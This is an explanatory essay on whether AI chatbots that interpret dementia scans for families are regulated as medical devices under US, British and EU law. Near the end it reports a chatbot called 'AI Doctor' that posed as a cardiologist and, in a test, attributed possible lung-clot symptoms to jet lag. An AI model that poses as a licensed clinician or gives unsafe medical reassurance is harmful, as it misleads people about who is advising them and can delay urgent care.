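A product's legal status depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker intends. In the EU, and similarly in the United States, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025, *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*).

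The EU and the US use different evidence to establish that intention. The EU's Medical Device Regulation refers to the manufacturer's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. American regulators look for "objective intent". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), they can infer it from the company's words, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances include the company knowing that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither its label nor its advertising.

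When health professionals use an authorised device in a new way, the American rule limits the weight given to the company's knowledge of that use. The rule has no similar limit for relatives who use an unauthorised chatbot, so a company that knows families upload brain scans can't rely on that protection.

Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists internal company documents and claims that the company never made public among the other evidence of intended use that the FDA, which regulates devices as well as drugs, may consider. A system prompt is arguably both an internal document and part of the product's design. If it instructs the model to act as an imaging expert and list possible diseases, it could weaken a web page's claim that the product is only educational. According to RAPS's *How an FDA Proposed Rule for Tobacco Products*, the agency has stated that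 a maker's "subjective claims of intent" don't bind it.

### The American test for decision support

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
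2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An assistant that reads scans for families fails the first and third conditions. It fails the first because the FDA counts measuring a structure, or identifying it as normal or abnormal, as analysing an image. This applies even to a phone photograph of a hospital screen, because the agency's definition covers pictures taken for another reason if software analyses them for a medical purpose. It fails the third because, under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

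In one of the FDA's examples, a program drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and preferences, and a clinician can revise it. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against that program. If the program also analyses PET scans, it becomes a focus of the agency's oversight, even though a clinician still makes the final decision. Another example of a device is software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image. AgenticAD's lists of diseases come close to this, although the assistant didn't label them as ranked.

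The guidance gives makers of professional software some leeway to offer a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A family assistant can't use that leeway because it doesn't meet the other conditions, which the software must meet first.

Software that fails these conditions is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Even then, the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the device is low-risk. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, includes coaching software that helps patients manage a condition among these low-risk devices, if it doesn't suggest specific treatments. According to the Navigator, the FDA focuses its oversight on software that analyses an individual patient's data and gives specific outputs for diagnosis or treatment, including programs that detect abnormalities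 in images.

### When a disclaimer fits the product

American law recognizes patient education as a category. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software for general patient education, even if it selects information to suit a particular person. A tool that helps a daughter prepare questions about her father's condition would easily fit this category.

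The same list includes software that displays scans during a patient consultation with a constant notice such as "for informational purposes only and not intended for diagnostic use". The scan-reading template that resembles AgenticAD has a similar disclaimer. The notice is accurate for the consultation software, which only displays a picture for people to discuss, but the template includes a request for a diagnosis.

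A disclaimer is therefore useful evidence of purpose, but much weaker evidence when the design, marketing or output conflicts with it. AgenticAD's page, for example, is titled "Medical Imaging Diagnosis Agent". A developer could easily change the title, but the severity ratings and lists of diseases would still suggest a diagnostic purpose.

A fixed list of red flags is general information, but telling a caregiver to call an ambulance because of her answers is advice about one patient. The FDA treats software that detects a stroke from patient information and alerts a professional as a device. However, its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives examples of low-risk functions for which the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules, including questionnaires that use symptoms to recommend a suitable type of health care facility. Asking about sudden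 confusion before the model processes the scan looks much more like such a questionnaire than like stroke-detection software. A developer shouldn't leave out urgent advice merely to make the product look educational.

### Great Britain and the European Union

In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the British regulator, the MHRA, says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model is likely to be a medical device if its developer does make such claims, or if someone develops, adapts, modifies or directs it towards a specifically medical purpose.

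A disclaimer addresses only the claims made about a product. A developer who writes a prompt for dementia scans and builds an upload page has arguably directed the model towards a medical purpose without retraining it. The MHRA's statement doesn't mention prompts, so this is an interpretation, but "directed toward" would mean very little if it covered only retraining.

A developer who builds on another company's model may not have records of how that company made and tested it. In the statement, the MHRA accepts that this can make the requirements difficult to meet, but it offers no exemption. The statement is more than three years old, and the agency has since set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, so developers should check for newer rules.

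Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for the EU in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They consider a patient-facing model likely to be device software if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis, monitoring or treatment decisions, while a model that gives general health information may fall outside device law. "Inform" could be read broadly, since even a cautious description of a scan may affect whether a family seeks further tests.

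If a scan assistant counts as a medical device in the EU, it will probably need an independent assessment before sale. The Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need this assessment.

Device makers in the EU must also plan for foreseeable misuse. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that this is unusually hard with language models because each prompt can change what the model is used for. In their example, a doctor asks a tool meant for detecting lung cancer to rule out a lung abscess. Similarly, a caregiver who types "So is it Alzheimer's?" could turn a report explainer into a diagnostic tool.

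Onitiu and colleagues suggest that developers start with the likely users and uses, then work backwards to define the product's purpose and risks. Their paper is about medical models for professionals, but the method also suits an assistant for families. Its developer can predict, before writing the prompt, that families will ask about Alzheimer's, so it isn't enough to state that the product is "not for diagnosis".

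A company that avoids device law can still be liable for harm. Xu (2026) explains in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which could be difficult if a doctor had also delayed the diagnosis.

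### Applying the rules to three products

The answers below are judgments, since none of the regulators' texts discusses a chatbot that explains dementia scans to families.

| Product | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that accepts any image | Probably not a device, unless the provider promotes or designs it for medical use | Unlikely to be a device without medical claims | Probably not a device without a stated medical purpose |
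| The same model with a dementia-scan prompt and upload page | Probably a device | Likely to be a device | Probably a device if the maker intends its answers to inform decisions about the patient |
| A tool that only explains existing reports | Probably not a device if it adds only general information | Uncertain | Uncertain, but general information may fall outside |

Offering a chatbot for general use helps a provider argue that it does not intend the chatbot to interpret scans. OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical guides support that argument, because they advise against using the companies' models to interpret CT or MRI scans. But both companies know that people ask their chatbots medical questions, and the argument is weaker for a version that the provider markets for health.

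The developer's best argument for the dementia-scan page is that the assistant only teaches a family what a picture shows. In the United States, this argument has to rest on the assistant's purpose alone, because the exemption for decision support doesn't cover image analysis. The argument is weak if the assistant reports a lesion and suggests causes, but it would be more convincing if the page used the picture only to identify the type of scan and then explained what such scans can show. Bazgir and colleagues presented AgenticAD as a blueprint, so these questions would matter most if somebody offered it to families.

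The duties would probably fall on the developer of the page rather than the company that made the model. Under the American rule on intended uses, a seller who intends a product for a new use has to supply labelling for it. The MHRA likewise expects the maker of the finished device to show that it is safe.

The report explainer is the hardest tool to classify. A radiologist's report is medical information, so the tool avoids the problem of image analysis. The FDA's list of non-devices includes software that displays a professional's findings with general information about them, unless the software is meant to interpret those findings. "The Scheltens scale runs from 0 to 4" is clearly general information. "Your father's average of 1.5 is normal for a man of 76" applies a cut-off to one patient and looks more like interpretation, although the family would find it more useful. A developer could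 reduce the legal risk by explaining that doctors use different cut-offs at different ages and suggesting that the family ask which one applies.

These rules probably treat a dementia assistant with a careful prompt and a symptom check as a medical device, but not a general chatbot that comments freely on any scan. A developer could therefore try to avoid them by removing the word "dementia" and offering a general picture explainer, which would leave families with fewer safeguards.

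### What the model providers allow

A developer also has a contract with the company that supplies the model. Freyer and colleagues reported in January 2025 that most providers' terms restricted the use of their models for clinical decisions or medical advice.

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, barred tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy allowed medical guidance to consumers only if a qualified professional reviewed the output before the consumer received it and the developer disclosed the use of AI. An assistant that comments on a particular patient's scan would probably need a clinician under either policy, but one that explains what a hippocampus is probably wouldn't. Providers revise these terms often, so developers have to check the current version.

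Ordinary users can still upload scans, and Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* points out that no clinician reviews the answers of ChatGPT Health or Claude in real time. A small developer may therefore have to pay for clinical review that the model's own provider doesn't use. The law firm also notes that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, typically doesn't apply to such consumer services. A daughter who uploads her father's report can't assume the uploaded copy has the same legal protection as his hospital record.

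### AI that poses as a clinician

Some laws address how an assistant presents itself, whether or not it is a medical device. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from using terms that falsely imply that the advice comes from a licensed human professional. The ban covers both advertising and the way the system works.

Freyer and colleagues describe an app with the kind of presentation such a law targets. Health Tracker: BP Monitor had an estimated five million downloads and included a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". Users could choose a cartoon specialist that introduced itself with lines such as "Hello, I'm a cardiologist". When first opened, the app displayed a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional medical advice.

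A scan assistant could break such a law by calling itself a neuroradiologist. It is less clear whether AgenticAD's page title would, because it suggests a medical function but not necessarily a licensed human. A developer can easily comply by giving the assistant a plain name and stating that it is software. This removes one source of false trust but does not make the scan readings more accurate.

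State protections could also change. A December 2025 executive order authorised the US Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, according to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a 2026 article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center.

### Whether regulators should enforce the rules

Freyer and colleagues argue that regulators should already be removing unsafe products. In one of their tests, a user told the chatbot AI Doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. It suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, without mentioning that a blood clot in the lungs could cause these symptoms. The researchers listed 16 health apps built on language models, none of which had approval as a medical device. They found no evidence of enforcement in the EU or the United States.

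The researchers don't want to ban such apps altogether. They propose clearer testing standards, faster routes to approval for responsible developers, and enforcement against dangerous products in the meantime. One of them, Stephen Gilbert, has consulted for Ada Health and holds share options in the company, which makes a symptom checker and could benefit from action against unapproved rivals. His financial interest is a reason to read the policy argument carefully, but the jet-lag answer is unsafe regardless of it.

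In the Harvard article, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile go further and argue that ChatGPT Health is itself a medical device. OpenAI describes the service as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile reply that people will predictably use it for diagnosis. If OpenAI doesn't build in restrictions to prevent this, they argue, that design choice reveals the company's intention.

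The American rule gives this argument some support, because design and known use can both count as evidence. But failing to prevent a use isn't the same as intending it, and the argument could make almost any general chatbot count as a medical device. What OpenAI built and promoted would be stronger evidence. The company offered to help people understand test results using their own health records, and Epstein Becker Green reports that it worked with more than 260 physicians to review the model's answers. That work may well have made the service safer, but it also makes the product harder to present as a general tool that people happen to use for health.

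Opponents of tighter regulation emphasise access and cost. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4, and supports tools that explain test results in plain language. Access and cost are serious concerns for families who can't easily reach or afford a professional, but they are a much better argument for letting chatbots explain reports than for letting them read scans.

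In January 2026 Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US FDA, said in an interview that companies "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation unless they claimed that a product was medical grade (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). The agency's written guidance is stricter, since it treats recommendations to caregivers as a device function whether or not the maker claims medical quality. A developer who relied on the interview could misjudge whether the product is regulated.

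Enforcement was still rare when McCarty (2026) reported, in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, that generative AI had largely escaped the FDA's oversight. Enforcing the existing rules only against small dementia apps would leave families free to ask a general chatbot instead. A more useful approach would apply the same standard to any product, large or small, that its maker promotes for explaining patients' scans, and leave alone tools that explain a scan's written report without adding findings.

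The FDA hasn't adopted such a policy. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. The paper proposes no policy changes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency is considering rating products partly by how independently they act, with the lowest rating for those that give information without directing the user to do anything. An educational assistant would rate low on that scale, but the agency is also considering how serious a wrong answer could be. An assistant that wrongly describes a scan as normal could delay treatment for a brain bleed, even if it doesn't tell the caregiver to do anything.

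The paper also explores testing AI in roughly the way medical schools test students. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the exam could cover communication and whether a product recognises safety problems and escalates them. Both would be relevant to an assistant for families. But developers who use another company's model might struggle to supply the evidence. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that they may not know how that company trained, tested or updated the model.

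The FDA has cleared UpDoc's diabetes app, which talks patients through changes to their insulin. The company describes it as the first device software with a patient-facing language model to get FDA clearance. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the doses under a plan that the patient's doctor sets, and the language model only handles the conversation. A scan assistant could divide the work similarly, with validated software measuring the brain, a radiologist confirming the findings and a language model explaining them.
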